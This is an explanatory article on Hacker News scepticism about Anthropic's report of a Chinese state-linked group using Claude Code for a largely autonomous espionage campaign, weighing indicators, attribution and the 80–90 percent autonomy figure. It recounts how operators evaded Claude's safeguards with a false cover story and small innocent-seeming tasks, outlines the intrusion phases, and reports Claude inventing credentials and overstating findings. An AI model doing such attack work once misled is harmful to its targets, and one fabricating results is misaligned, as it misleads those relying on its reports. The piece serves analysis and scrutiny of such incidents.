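# Hacker News skepticism of Anthropic's AI-orchestrated espionage report, November 2025

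## What did Anthropic report, and how did Hacker News first react?

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic said the group left most of the hands-on hacking to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can run commands and use software tools as well as write code. An agent here is an AI model that repeatedly acts, reads the result and chooses its next step. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large cyberattack carried out mostly without people.

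Within days, users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, were arguing at length about the report. Many doubted it, complaining that Anthropic had given defenders nothing technical to search for, that no outsider could check its figures for how much the AI had done alone, and that the report read like marketing.

### The campaign as Anthropic described it

Anthropic published a 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and a shorter web announcement with the same title for general readers. According to both, Anthropic detected suspicious activity on its own service in mid-September 2025. It investigated for the next ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. Anthropic told the public about two months after it first detected the activity.

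The operators targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but named none of the victims.

Anthropic called the group GTG-1002, short for Generative Threat Group. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes such names as the company's internal labels for actors it has seen abusing AI, so the label alone doesn't show whether other security firms already track GTG-1002 under another name. In its announcement, Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that this was a Chinese state-sponsored group.

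The operators built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, and the operators got around this by misleading the model about the purpose of their requests. Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. People chose a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, found and tested weaknesses in them, collected login credentials and used them to move further into the network, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value, and documented the operation. Human operators approved the move from mapping to attack, the use of stolen credentials, and the choice of what data to take.

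Anthropic concluded from this that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, its best-known figure. The report applies the figure to "tactical operations" and the announcement applies it to "the campaign", a difference that matters for judging how autonomous the attack was. According to the announcement, a person had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings during the attack and sometimes made data up. It listed credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. The company called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude, but it thought other leading models were probably open to the same misuse.

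Anthropic saw the small human role in the attack as new. Earlier in 2025 it had described a "vibe hacking" case in which an attacker used Claude but directed the operation closely. It wrote that people intervened much less often in the GTG-1002 attack, although it was larger. Both texts end by advising security teams to try AI for defence, a passage that critics soon quoted and called a sales pitch.

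### How Hacker News works

Paul Graham started Hacker News in 2007. Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he was then running, owns and funds the site, but the team behind it is editorially independent, according to the Hacker News *FAQ*. Users submit links, other users vote them up, and each link has a page of comments. Replies are indented under the comment they answer, so one comment can lead to a long discussion while the next gets no replies.

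Hacker News ranks stories by dividing their points by a power of the time since submission, so a new link needs fewer votes than an old one to rank high on the front page. It ranks comments within a thread the same way. User flags and moderators can also move a story, and software demotes overheated discussions. Users with enough "karma", roughly the upvotes on their posts minus the downvotes, can downvote comments, which fades their text. According to the FAQ, people should upvote a story because they find it intellectually interesting. A high rank is therefore a sign that many people wanted to read or discuss a story, but poor evidence that they believed it.

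People in these discussions often appealed to their own experience, but most commenters write under invented names. The site colours the names of new accounts green, and Y Combinator's alumni see the names of its founders in orange, but nothing identifies people who work in computer security. In the second of the two main threads on Hacker News, a user called qzzi claimed 30 years of professional hacking and called Anthropic's report garbage without giving a reason. MattPalmer1086, who claimed to work in security, found it useful, explaining briefly that it warned of the kinds of attack to expect. In another discussion, which the third-party reader site Frontpage copied, MattPalmer1086 also mentioned more than 30 years in the industry. Readers can't check either career from the page. If both are real, long experience led to opposite verdicts, and readers can only weigh whatever reasons each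 user gave.

### From the announcement to the second thread

The user koakuma-chan opened the first thread on November 13 by submitting Anthropic's announcement. Someone else submitted the 13-page report separately, and the moderator tomhow moved the comments on it into koakuma-chan's thread. About five hours after it opened, koakuma-chan's thread had 134 points and 88 comments, according to a copy of that day's front page on Frontpage.

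On November 14 Anthropic corrected the attack speed in its announcement from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Ars Technica, a technology news site, ran an article the same day, which technology24foryou reposted as *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). It described outside researchers as much more measured than Anthropic about the importance of the discovery. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a group that studies the security of AI systems, also published a sceptical post that day, "Anthropic Rides an Artificial Wave". A separate Hacker News thread about that post reached 74 points.

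On November 16, a security specialist who writes as djnn published "Anthropic's paper smells like bullshit". The second main Hacker News thread, about that post, opened at about the same time. Hacker News Highlights' *Anthropic's paper criticized, Open-source Zig book released* (2025), a recap of the site's top ten posts for November 17, lists it first. By then the argument had spread well beyond Hacker News. Toby Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, reported that some respected experts saw the case as a warning of what was coming and urged defenders to invest at once. He also set out other experts' questions about it. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected harsher criticism from security professionals and quoted djnn at length.

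### The first thread

Two copies preserve parts of the first thread. One, on Frontpage, dates from about an hour after the thread opened and has five comments with the commenters' names. The other, a snapshot of Hacker News from later that day, has about thirty comments without names. Hacker News leaves threads open for two weeks, so both copies show only first impressions. The larger one has about a third of the comments posted by the thread's fifth hour.

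Most of those thirty or so comments treat the campaign as real and ask what follows from it. One commenter was struck by how easily the model was misled. Such tricks had worked on language models for years, the commenter wrote, but a person with the same security skills would surely not accept a stranger's word that the job was legitimate. Two replies disputed the contrast. One said that language models aren't trained to verify whom they work for, and that forcing AI companies to check their users' identities would be as controversial as age verification. The other said that people fall for the same thing all the time, citing the staff of NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, who in the commenter's view think of their work as an ordinary nine-to-five. That comparison is loose, because NSO's employees can be expected to know what the company sells, whereas the operators had given Claude a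 false account of the task.

Another worry concerned open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them on their own machines. Anthropic had caught the group because its requests passed through Anthropic's servers. One commenter pointed out that if the attackers had run their own model, no AI company would have been watching, and reported raising their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Another suggested that Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, would have done just as well, citing its scores on tests of agent tasks. Someone else asked which open model really came close to Claude Code, and another commenter was amused that Chinese state hackers apparently preferred the American product. Nobody in the snapshot had tried the comparison. In the Berryville thread, a user called samuelknight, who claimed to run a start-up that automates security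 testing with agents, estimated that open models were six to nine months behind the best closed ones and expected attackers to be secretly hosting them by mid-2026. If that estimate was right, it would explain why a capable group used Claude even though Anthropic could see what it was doing.

The discussion of open-weight models overlapped with one about guardrails, the limits a company builds into a model so that it refuses certain requests. One commenter hoped Anthropic could add more of them without stopping people from attacking their own networks, a standard way to find weaknesses. A reply objected that this would give a large corporation the power of a censor while open models were close behind. Another commenter thought partial limits were unlikely to solve the problem. Attackers and defenders use the same technical steps, so Anthropic would have to block Claude from all security research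 to be sure of preventing a repeat. Someone else expected guardrails to stop only unskilled attackers, because open models were already so close to the best ones that the limits would make no real difference to the attackers worth worrying about.

The angriest comments were about responsibility. One commenter said the affair looked like aiding and abetting a crime, and at the very least a product liability nightmare. The user citrusx accused Anthropic of dressing up its own failure as a learning experience. Someone replied that the company had no obligation to disclose any of this and had given a fair account of a fault. The critics blamed Anthropic for letting the attack through, so their complaint depends on the report being true.

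A few comments on that first day criticized the report itself. One summarized it as a company arming criminals and then selling protection from them. A reply disagreed, saying Anthropic's point was that the same thing could happen with any model, including open-weight ones. Another commenter quoted Anthropic's sentence about the first documented large-scale attack "without substantial human intervention" and cited the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988 without human direction. The objection is fair to that sentence as worded, but it is weaker against the full report, which describes an AI that found weaknesses in particular targets, exploited them and then analyzed what it had stolen. The worm, by contrast, repeated a few fixed methods of entry on every machine it reached.

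Two smaller comments look more important in hindsight. One admiring summary repeated the figure of thousands of operations per second. Anthropic withdrew that figure the next day, so at least some of the early amazement was based on a mistake. Beneath it, someone asked how the agents had got into the technology companies, a question with no answer in the snapshot.

### The second thread

djnn raised a similar question. The post's main complaint was that the report contained no indicators of compromise (IoCs), which are traces such as internet addresses, domains or file hashes that defenders can search for in their own systems. djnn also complained that the report lacked a proper description of the attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), meaning how they worked. Security firms usually match TTPs to MITRE ATT&CK, the standard public catalogue of attack methods, which gives each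 method an ID number. Readers especially expect such details in a report on an advanced persistent threat (APT), the industry's term for a skilled and patient attacker, often working for a state.

The discussion beneath the post was mainly about whether to believe Anthropic. The available copy, which includes usernames, covers only about the first 14 hours. jmkni called the report "marketing fluff", and prinny_ objected that Anthropic had blamed a Chinese state group without showing evidence. EMM_386 defended the company, arguing that people were judging it by the standards of a security vendor when it is an AI developer warning of a new kind of attack. skybrian also wanted better evidence, but doubted that Anthropic had made the story up.

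The link at the top of a thread strongly influences what people discuss. The first thread linked to Anthropic's own announcement and the second to a post attacking it, so the difference between them is not good evidence that one crowd changed its mind. People had also argued both sides in the Berryville thread before djnn's criticism appeared.

The disagreement is clear from an exchange in the second thread, where JKCalhoun asked the sceptics whether they thought such an attack was impossible or only distrusted Anthropic's account of it, and added that a plausible scenario should be alarming enough. zaphirplane replied that a plausible report is still very far from a credible one. JKCalhoun conceded the point and admitted giving Anthropic the benefit of the doubt because of a lack of information.

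## Why did the missing technical indicators matter, and was the attribution to China supported?

djnn's post began from what a threat-intelligence report is for. The Stack quotes the passage at length. The main purpose of such a report, djnn wrote, is to tell other organisations about a new kind of attack and help them find it on their own networks, usually with domain names and file hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, so a defender can look for a known malicious file without having a copy of it. djnn also expected the internet addresses the attacks came from, any phishing emails and their dates, the names of the attackers' tools, a mapping to MITRE ATT&CK and some recommendations. Apart from the recommendations, which amount to general advice about trying AI for defence, Anthropic's report has none of these.

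Some of djnn's other complaints went too far. In a passage that a commenter copied into the second Hacker News thread, djnn asked how Claude had harvested credentials and whether it had got into cloud systems, and added that readers did not even know what kind of systems the attack had affected. But Anthropic had said that Claude tried to log in to systems including databases, internal programming interfaces, container registries (stores of packaged software) and logging systems. It had also described the theft of passwords, system configurations and proprietary data. It gave the types of tool the attackers used but named no products. Readers could form a rough picture of the intrusions but had nothing specific to search for on their own networks.

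Murray explained that an organisation can infer that a campaign hit it if it finds the campaign's tools on its network, or traffic from the same attacking computers. He contrasted Anthropic's report with the work of the US cyber agency CISA, which had recently joined agencies around the world in publishing detailed indicators for a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign. Without such details, he wrote, defenders could not tell whether GTG-1002 had attacked them too.

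Anthropic notified affected organisations, which reduces the harm from leaving out the indicators. However, it could see only what the group did through Claude, and it reported evidence that the operators had handed their access to other teams after the first intrusions. A published list of addresses might have helped a victim notice those teams if they worked without Claude.

CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes a similar complaint from Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, who wrote that the report had no indicators and that its techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". His second point somewhat weakens his first. If existing detections work, a well-monitored company could have noticed the intrusion without Anthropic's help, though it would have needed Anthropic's indicators to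 learn that the intruder was GTG-1002.

The Stack compared Anthropic's report with two others from the month before. On October 8, 2025, the security firm Volexity published a report on UTA0388, a group it believed was linked to China and using language models. Volexity included both TTPs and indicators. It also explained that it is hard to tell from outside whether an attacker is using AI. No single piece of evidence proves it, so Volexity relied on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on decisions that made no sense. Anthropic had much better evidence of AI use because it could watch the model at work, but it published much less that others could check.

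The other report came from OpenAI, which had mapped attackers' misuse of its models to ATT&CK. It is the closer comparison because OpenAI, like Anthropic, is an AI developer.

### Was there anything to publish?

EMM_386 objected to judging Anthropic as a security vendor and compared the report to Microsoft announcing that people were using Excel macros to deliver malware. In this view, the report was meant for AI researchers, policymakers and other AI companies, and nobody should have read it as the kind of dossier that Mandiant, a security firm, publishes on a Russian hacking group. EMM_386 also asked what the indicators would even be, and jokingly suggested malicious Claude Code API keys (the codes customers use to connect to the service).

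63stack replied that a company that isn't a security vendor should leave it to the vendors to announce a "highly sophisticated cyber espionage operation" by a state-sponsored group. zaphar thought this made no sense, since a company can have useful information about its own product whatever business it is in. zaphar is right that Anthropic was entitled to speak, but a claim about a foreign state needs the same evidence whoever makes it. Anthropic also credited the investigation to its own Threat Intelligence team, which it described as a dedicated group that investigates real cases of misuse. That makes it hard to excuse the report by saying that readers mistook it for a different kind of document.

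padolsey answered the question of what the indicators would be with "Prompts." EMM_386 objected that the prompts were not the key to the attack, because the operators had split the work into small tasks that each looked like legitimate security testing. padolsey accepted that no single request would look malicious, but thought Anthropic could have described the overall pattern, including how many tasks ran in parallel, at what pace, and whether earlier calls to Claude had written the later prompts. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, asked for something similar in a comment that CyberScoop quotes. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said defenders would find it harder to learn from them without prompts, code samples and examples of failure.

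Anthropic had a reasonable case for withholding the prompts. Most of what padolsey wanted would help other AI companies, which see prompts, more than attack victims, who see only the resulting traffic. It might also help imitators, and ineedasername argued that even general details of how the attackers tricked Claude would give them something to build on.

Anthropic had a weaker case for withholding everything else. ACCount37 argued that there were no indicators to give, because this was an AI doing what a human hacker does, only faster, and not malware or an exploit. hereme888, who said they were not an expert, doubted that an attack whose code keeps changing would leave any fixed hashes. They were largely right about hashes. The group relied mostly on open-source tools, and the hash of a common network scanner would also match the copies that legitimate security testers use. Claude also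 wrote attack code tailored to particular weaknesses, and a hash of that code might never match anything on another victim's machines.

But human hackers leave traces too, and the report describes several places where this group must have left some. It ran commands from dedicated machines, which had internet addresses. It used callback servers, which a target's computer contacts when an exploit works, alerting the attacker. In one example, Claude created a new user account on the victim's system as a way back in. Such addresses, domains and account names go out of date, and the group could have replaced them after Anthropic banned its accounts, but a defender could still have checked them against old logs. Publishing them would have taught imitators very little, and less than the architecture that Anthropic did publish. mbgsec (2025), a security blog, complained that the report had no indicators,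 code or network captures but did contain a blueprint for any capable hacker to reproduce the approach.

Anthropic did have indicators. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared them with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. This answers EMM_386's question and removes one reason for suspecting that Anthropic had invented the case. However, organisations without such agreements did not receive the indicators, and outsiders still could not check Anthropic's account.

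Some sceptics wanted a working demonstration instead. padolsey endorsed "PoC || GTFO", a rude hacker slogan demanding a proof of concept. cosmosgenius suggested that Anthropic could begin by reproducing the attack in isolation, and praised Google's Project Zero as a model. A demonstration would have shown that Claude could carry out such an attack. But djnn had never denied that attackers were using agents and, as several commenters pointed out, was complaining about the lack of evidence that this particular campaign had happened as described. Technical indicators are much more direct evidence of that, because a second organisation can find them in its own records.

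### From China to the Chinese state

The attribution had even less public support. Neither Anthropic's full report nor its announcement gives any grounds for it. In the report, Anthropic stated as fact that a Chinese state-sponsored group had conducted the operation. The announcement is more careful, using "high confidence", a phrase analysts use to mark a judgement. Anthropic does not appear to have softened the wording in response to criticism. Its November 14 correction notice mentions only the attack speed and an added link, and the copy of the report that mbgsec reproduced on November 16 still has the unqualified wording.

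In the second thread, snowwrestler pointed out that an attack from China is very different from an attack sponsored by the Chinese government, and described three ways people usually get from one to the other. Some assume that anything bad from China must be the state's doing, which is inaccurate. Others match the evidence to the known habits and infrastructure of groups that analysts already tie to the state. Intelligence agencies can sometimes trace the connection inside the Chinese government, but they rarely share that with companies. snowwrestler hoped that Anthropic had not just assumed state sponsorship, and doubted that the company had secret intelligence. That left matching, and analysts who match evidence against public data are expected to add to that data in return.

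thinkingemote was less sure about the intelligence agencies. Governments do help their own industries, this commenter wrote, and the lack of detail looked like the work of people who were not allowed to share it. That is possible, but vagueness is equally what one would expect from a company with thin evidence.

rfoo thought that a public report should at least explain its reasoning, and linked to a report about ten years old from the Russian security firm Kaspersky. According to rfoo, Kaspersky had established solid technical links between the campaign it was tracking and earlier ones that analysts had already attributed. If Kaspersky could do that a decade ago, rfoo saw no excuse for Anthropic.

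ACCount37 tried to supply the missing reasoning, writing that investigators look at whom the attackers targeted, what they wanted and when they worked, and that few groups keep Chinese office hours and care mainly about Taiwanese government systems. None of this is in Anthropic's report, which mentions neither Taiwan nor working hours. Part of it matches what Klein told CyberScoop, though CyberScoop's article does not mention Taiwan either. Klein said the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He also cited overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and a choice of targets that suited the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. He said he could not reveal everything.

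Klein's reasons for the attribution are better than the sceptics assumed, but they vary in strength, and he described the supporting evidence without producing it. Office hours are weak evidence, because China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia. Observing a Chinese holiday narrows the list, but employees of an ordinary Chinese company would keep the same hours and holidays. The targets indicate more about who might want the stolen data. The overlap in infrastructure, the second of snowwrestler's routes, is potentially the strongest reason. But Klein did not say which earlier group he meant or what the two had in common, and attackers can rent the same servers or copy one another's methods.

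lmeyerov raised an alternative that nobody in the thread answered. Many companies now sell automated security testing by AI agents, and their developers presumably use VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from. How did Anthropic know that it was not looking at one of them? The operators' cover story, that they worked for legitimate security firms, makes this a fair question. What they did makes an innocent explanation unlikely. A legitimate tester has the target's permission, and Anthropic said it had confirmed several successful intrusions and notified affected organisations, at least one of which would presumably have recognised a test it had ordered. This rules out an authorised test more convincingly than it identifies a state. A private contractor or a criminal group could have done the same things.

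The attribution also depends on what "state-sponsored" means, which Anthropic did not define. dangus thought it could include a government that deliberately ignores the hacking. spopejoy objected that nearly every criminal group pays off some official, so this definition would make the term meaningless.

neves did not believe that a start-up without security experience could easily catch Chinese government hackers. f311a, who claimed to have worked for a company that investigates such groups, described them as often careless. In dozens of cases, f311a wrote, they had put their own files, including private keys and command histories, on an open web server, where search engines indexed them. f311a still did not trust Anthropic's report.

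Others asked why Chinese spies would use an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that in their place she would have built something in-house, and suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Aeolun offered a simpler explanation in the second thread, that the worst Anthropic could do was close the account, and the attackers would then open another. Saade's theory needs much more evidence than Aeolun's, and a group that only wanted the best available tool would have behaved the same way.

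The thirteen-page report offers no proof of Chinese state sponsorship. A user on X gave Claude the report and asked for a yes or no on whether there was any such proof, and kkzz99 posted the result on Hacker News as a sign that Claude did not believe Anthropic. progval instead asked Claude whether there was any reason to doubt the conclusion, and thought its answer mostly followed the new slant of the question. shalmanese read the second answer as equally dubious.

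### What Anthropic disclosed in June 2026

Anthropic returned to the case on June 3, 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity over the previous year and mapped their actions to the ATT&CK catalogue. ATT&CK divides attacks into 14 tactics (an attacker's goals at each stage) and many techniques for achieving them. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. The text names only a few of these techniques with their ID numbers, such as logging in to remote machines and compressing stolen data.

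Anthropic's report also described one intrusion in broad outline. The group ran Claude Code on a machine with Kali Linux, an operating system with built-in security-testing tools. According to the fuller copy on Anthropic's main site, Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server to reach the victim's internal cloud systems. There it collected keys and access tokens and used them to move between systems, finding administration portals, databases and logging servers. It then packaged tens of thousands of internal records and documents about the company's architecture, and a human operator directed the final download.

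This was a real answer to several of djnn's questions, about seven months late.

| What critics asked for | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping to ATT&CK | None | Totals and a few technique IDs |
| Tools | Types only | Kali Linux; most tools still unnamed |
| Systems reached | Databases, internal interfaces, logging systems | Cloud systems and administration portals as well |
| Domains, addresses, hashes | None | None |
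| Victims | Sectors only | Government and critical infrastructure, unnamed |
| Grounds for blaming China | None | None |

Anthropic again said it shared technical indicators with partners in government and industry, so its policy had not changed. Its shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), calls the operation state-sponsored without giving a reason. It also dates the disruption to November 2025, when Anthropic published its report. The company had begun banning the accounts in September, and that difference would matter to a defender searching old logs.

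The June study partly excuses the missing ATT&CK mapping. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, which was not exceptional. The median account in the study used 16, and dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk used about as many as GTG-1002. According to the June study, the danger lay in how the group used an AI agent to connect the steps, and ATT&CK has no ID for that. A mapping in November would therefore have missed what Anthropic considered new, but defenders could still have used it to see which of their existing detections to check.

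MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK, has since added an entry called "Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign" that assigns technique IDs to individual steps, including writing the exploit and storing stolen data in structured files. The entry shows that Anthropic's prose contained enough detail for someone else to do at least some of the mapping djnn wanted. Because its descriptions follow the November report closely, the entry is poor evidence that the campaign took place.

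The new material got little attention on Hacker News. One user submitted the analysis by Guru and colleagues, and Anthropic's summary appeared as a separate submission. Copies of the two submissions saved on the day of posting show one point and no comments for each. Many of the people who had demanded technical details in November probably never saw them.

### Outside confirmation

No government or victim appears to have confirmed the campaign publicly, so the public account depends on Anthropic's word. The victims' silence is only weak evidence against the attacks, because victims of espionage often prefer to keep quiet and Anthropic had named none of them.

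Beijing denied any involvement, according to The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, citing The New York Times, reports that a foreign ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking. A government would say that whether or not it was responsible, so the denial is little evidence either way. The AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* page, part of a public catalogue of harms involving AI, does not endorse either side's account. It says Anthropic "reportedly" identified the campaign and calls the group a "purported" Chinese state-linked one.

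## Was the attack as autonomous as Anthropic said?

Anthropic's best-known figure for the campaign, that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, depends on the company's own records, as does the rest of the public account. In the full report, Anthropic based the figure on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns" but did not explain what it had counted. The figure could be a share of hours, commands, tasks or something else, and each would imply a different role for the human operators.

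### What the figure could mean

In the report, Anthropic credits Claude with 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work" and estimates the operators' part at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". The two ranges add up to 100 percent, but they are shares of different things. If the operators did at least a tenth of the tactical work and also the strategic work, such as choosing targets, their share of the total must be higher than their share of the tactical work. In the announcement, Anthropic dropped the distinction and applied the 80 to 90 percent figure to the whole campaign.

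Two examples in the report allow a rough check of Anthropic's claim. In the first, Claude scans a target, finds a flaw that lets an outsider send requests through the target's own server, writes an attack for it, breaks in and looks around. In the second, it logs in to a database with stolen credentials, extracts account details, creates a back door and sorts the stolen data. For each example, Anthropic gives a range for how long Claude and the operator spent.

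| | Breaking in | Extracting a database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's time | 1–4 hours | 2–6 hours |
| Operator's time | 2–10 minutes | 5–20 minutes |
| Operator's share of the time | 0.8–14% | 1.4–14% |
| Steps listed for Claude | 14 | 9 |
| Steps listed for the operator | 2 | 2 |
| Operator's share of the steps | 12.5% | 18% |

The lowest estimates of the operator's share of the time combine the operator's shortest time with Claude's longest (2 minutes out of 242, for instance), and the highest do the reverse (10 out of 70). If longer runs also needed longer reviews, which seems likely, the operator's share was about 3 to 5 percent, and Claude did even more of the work, measured by time, than Anthropic claimed.

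Clock time is a poor measure of who did the work. A network scan can take hours and need almost no thought, while someone can read the results and decide whether to go ahead with the attack in ten minutes. Claude's hours presumably include time spent waiting for ordinary tools such as scanners and password crackers. Anthropic divides the work between Claude and people, which leaves no share for conventional software, even though it also describes custom "orchestration logic" that tracked the attack and moved it from one phase to the next.

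Counting actions would make the human share tiny. Even with six human decisions, the top of Anthropic's estimate, and only 1,000 requests, the AI's share would be 99.4 percent. Counting the steps listed in the two examples gives Claude 88 percent of the first and 82 percent of the second. Both results fall within Anthropic's range, but this may be a coincidence, because the count depends on how finely the writer divided the work, and "Maps attack surface" could easily have been three steps.

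The difficulty of the work done by Claude and by the operators is harder to measure. Claude found a flaw in a live system and wrote working attack code for it, which takes skill. The operators picked the targets, invented the cover story and decided when to go further. Those decisions might have taken expertise, or the operators might have approved nearly everything Claude proposed, which would make the attack more autonomous than the figure suggests. It would be less autonomous if they often sent Claude back to try again. Anthropic has not published how often the operators approved Claude's proposals or sent it back.

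Neither example includes the time people spent building the framework. They had to write it and connect Claude to tools for running remote commands, controlling a browser, analysing code and testing weaknesses. Suppose, for illustration, that this took 100 hours and that Claude then worked for ten hours on each of 30 targets. Building the framework would account for a quarter of the total hours, but only about 3 percent if there were 300 targets. The omission matters much more for judging this campaign than for judging what the same group could do next. CyberScoop made a similar point in a November 2025 headline, which said the campaign "still required a ton of human work".

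### The request rate

Anthropic's main argument for the attack's autonomy was its speed, which Anthropic initially overstated. On November 14, it changed "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". A commenter in the first Hacker News thread had been amazed by a rate similar to the original figure.

That is roughly a thousandfold difference. At two requests per second, 5,000 requests take about 42 minutes. Claude's sessions in this campaign sometimes lasted several days, so the peak may have been a small part of the total activity.

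In the second Hacker News thread, gpi called the correction "telling". AstroBen wrote that no technical person could have mixed up the two rates. edanm replied sarcastically that technical people are well known never to make mistakes, and SiempreViernes answered that serious people have colleagues check their work for obvious ones. SiempreViernes has the better argument. The full report gives the lower rate, so the error probably arose in writing the announcement rather than in analysing the attack. It is still a good reason to be careful with the announcement's other numbers, including its looser use of the 80 to 90 percent figure, but it does not show whether publicity was driving the writing.

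wging raised a more serious objection, which applies to the corrected rate as well. Anthropic had written that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". wging, passing on a point from someone on Twitter, found it odd to assume that no human could program a computer to do several things per second, or to act differently depending on the last result. sublimefire added that existing open-source attack tools are already very capable, and that a language model might be just one more tool in the chain.

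The objection is right about speed. A person couldn't type each command at several operations per second, but an ordinary script can easily go faster than that. The requests could also have come from many copies of Claude working on different targets at once, each fairly slowly. Anthropic was monitoring the use of its own model, so Claude was involved in some way, but the rate doesn't show whether Claude was choosing the next step or a script was feeding it a fixed series of small jobs.

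Anthropic's second argument, which got less attention, was that far more data went into Claude than text came out. Anthropic took this as confirmation that the model was analysing stolen information and not writing explanations for a person to read. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish who was in charge. A script that gave Claude one stolen file after another and asked for a one-word label would produce the same pattern.

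In June 2026, in the same analysis that mapped the campaign to ATT&CK, Guru and colleagues wrote that the AI had decided what to probe next "without waiting for operator input". They also reported that it changed its approach when it met unexpected systems, including one for signing container images (packaged software). A fixed script would probably have failed there, so this is much stronger evidence for Anthropic's account than the attack's speed. But the evidence is Anthropic's own description of logs it holds.

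The June analysis also made the operators' role clearer. A person had directed the final download, so Guru and colleagues inferred that the operators had kept control of the consequential decisions. In its November announcement, Anthropic had written that the data left the victims' systems "with minimal human supervision". Both statements can be true if the person only gave the final order, but the later one suggests a larger human role. In its shorter June summary, Anthropic gave no percentage and wrote that the model needed human input only "at a few key moments".

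Anthropic could settle most of this by publishing figures from its logs. Without revealing any prompts, it could report how many messages the operators typed in each session, how long Claude typically ran between them, and how often an operator rejected its proposals. The data padolsey requested on the attack's timing and parallelism would have covered part of this. Without such numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the 80 to 90 percent figure is a measurement or an informed guess.

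### Claude's mistakes and the experts' doubts

Anthropic's admission that Claude exaggerated and invented results is one of the best reasons to doubt that the attack ran smoothly. Anthropic wrote in the full report that Claude "frequently overstated findings", but in the announcement it wrote only that Claude "didn't always work perfectly" and described the mistakes as occasional.

These mistakes affect how to read the 80 to 90 percent figure because checking Claude's results is also part of the work. Software could have done some of the checking, by trying a stolen password or using the attackers' callback servers to confirm that an exploit had worked. Deciding whether a supposedly secret document was already public is harder to automate, and if a person did that, the 5 to 20 minutes in the database example may not have been enough. Time Claude spent on useless work, such as pursuing a credential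 it had invented, may also inflate its share.

Outside experts doubted the claim partly because it did not match their experience. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. He asked why the models gave the attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time when everyone else got flattery, refusals and hallucinations. Tentler misread the figure, which is Claude's share of the work, not how often it complied or succeeded. By Anthropic's account, Claude often hallucinated for the attackers too.

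The objection about refusals is easier to answer. In the second thread, neuroelectron complained that Claude rejected nine out of ten harmless requests yet had helped with real attacks. Others replied that Claude had rarely or never refused them anything, and ACCount37 claimed to have got past a model's safety filters in about an hour. The operators also used a cover story and gave Claude small, innocent-looking tasks, so they had reason to expect fewer refusals than someone who openly asked for help with a crime.

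KaiserPro had tried something similar at a large technology company, where staff were asked to break into a mock printer and a badly maintained Linux machine with help from a model adapted for security work. The model helped a little, but KaiserPro could not see how such a model would be useful for coordinating an attack. cadamsdotcom replied that this was an earlier generation of models and that newer ones might do much better. That was a fair reply, since capabilities were changing fast, but it only weakens KaiserPro's evidence without providing any for Anthropic's account.

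Ars Technica also asked how useful the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether more traditional methods would have done better. Nobody can answer that without knowing how often human teams succeed against similar targets. A low success rate may also be acceptable to an attacker who spends only a few minutes of their own time on each target. The success rate is weak evidence about autonomy, since an AI can also fail without human help.

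The same article reported that researchers compared AI to Metasploit, a toolkit hackers have used for decades to run known attacks. The comparison fits the campaign's techniques, which relied mostly on open-source tools. It fits less well if Claude read the results and chose the next attack, because a person or a script normally does that with Metasploit.

### The argument from plausibility

Several people in the second thread believed the account because they had seen agents do comparable things. notpublic, who had used Claude for some time, found the claims "quite plausible" and thought that people who had never tried coding assistants underestimated them, while users tended to overestimate them. stingraycharles described letting Claude log in to servers and investigate network faults by itself, but warned that a person had to step in when it went down the wrong path. Anthropic reported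 a similar ability and a similar need for supervision.

ineedasername broke the claim into two requirements. The attackers had to get past Claude's safeguards, and they had to give it hacking tools. Neither seemed hard, and after that Claude would be using software much as it does for any customer. As an example, ineedasername had recently given a small Chinese open-weight model a single prompt on a home computer, and it had written code to download research papers and pick out the relevant ones. That shows a model can choose among results, but sorting papers is much easier than moving through a defended network.

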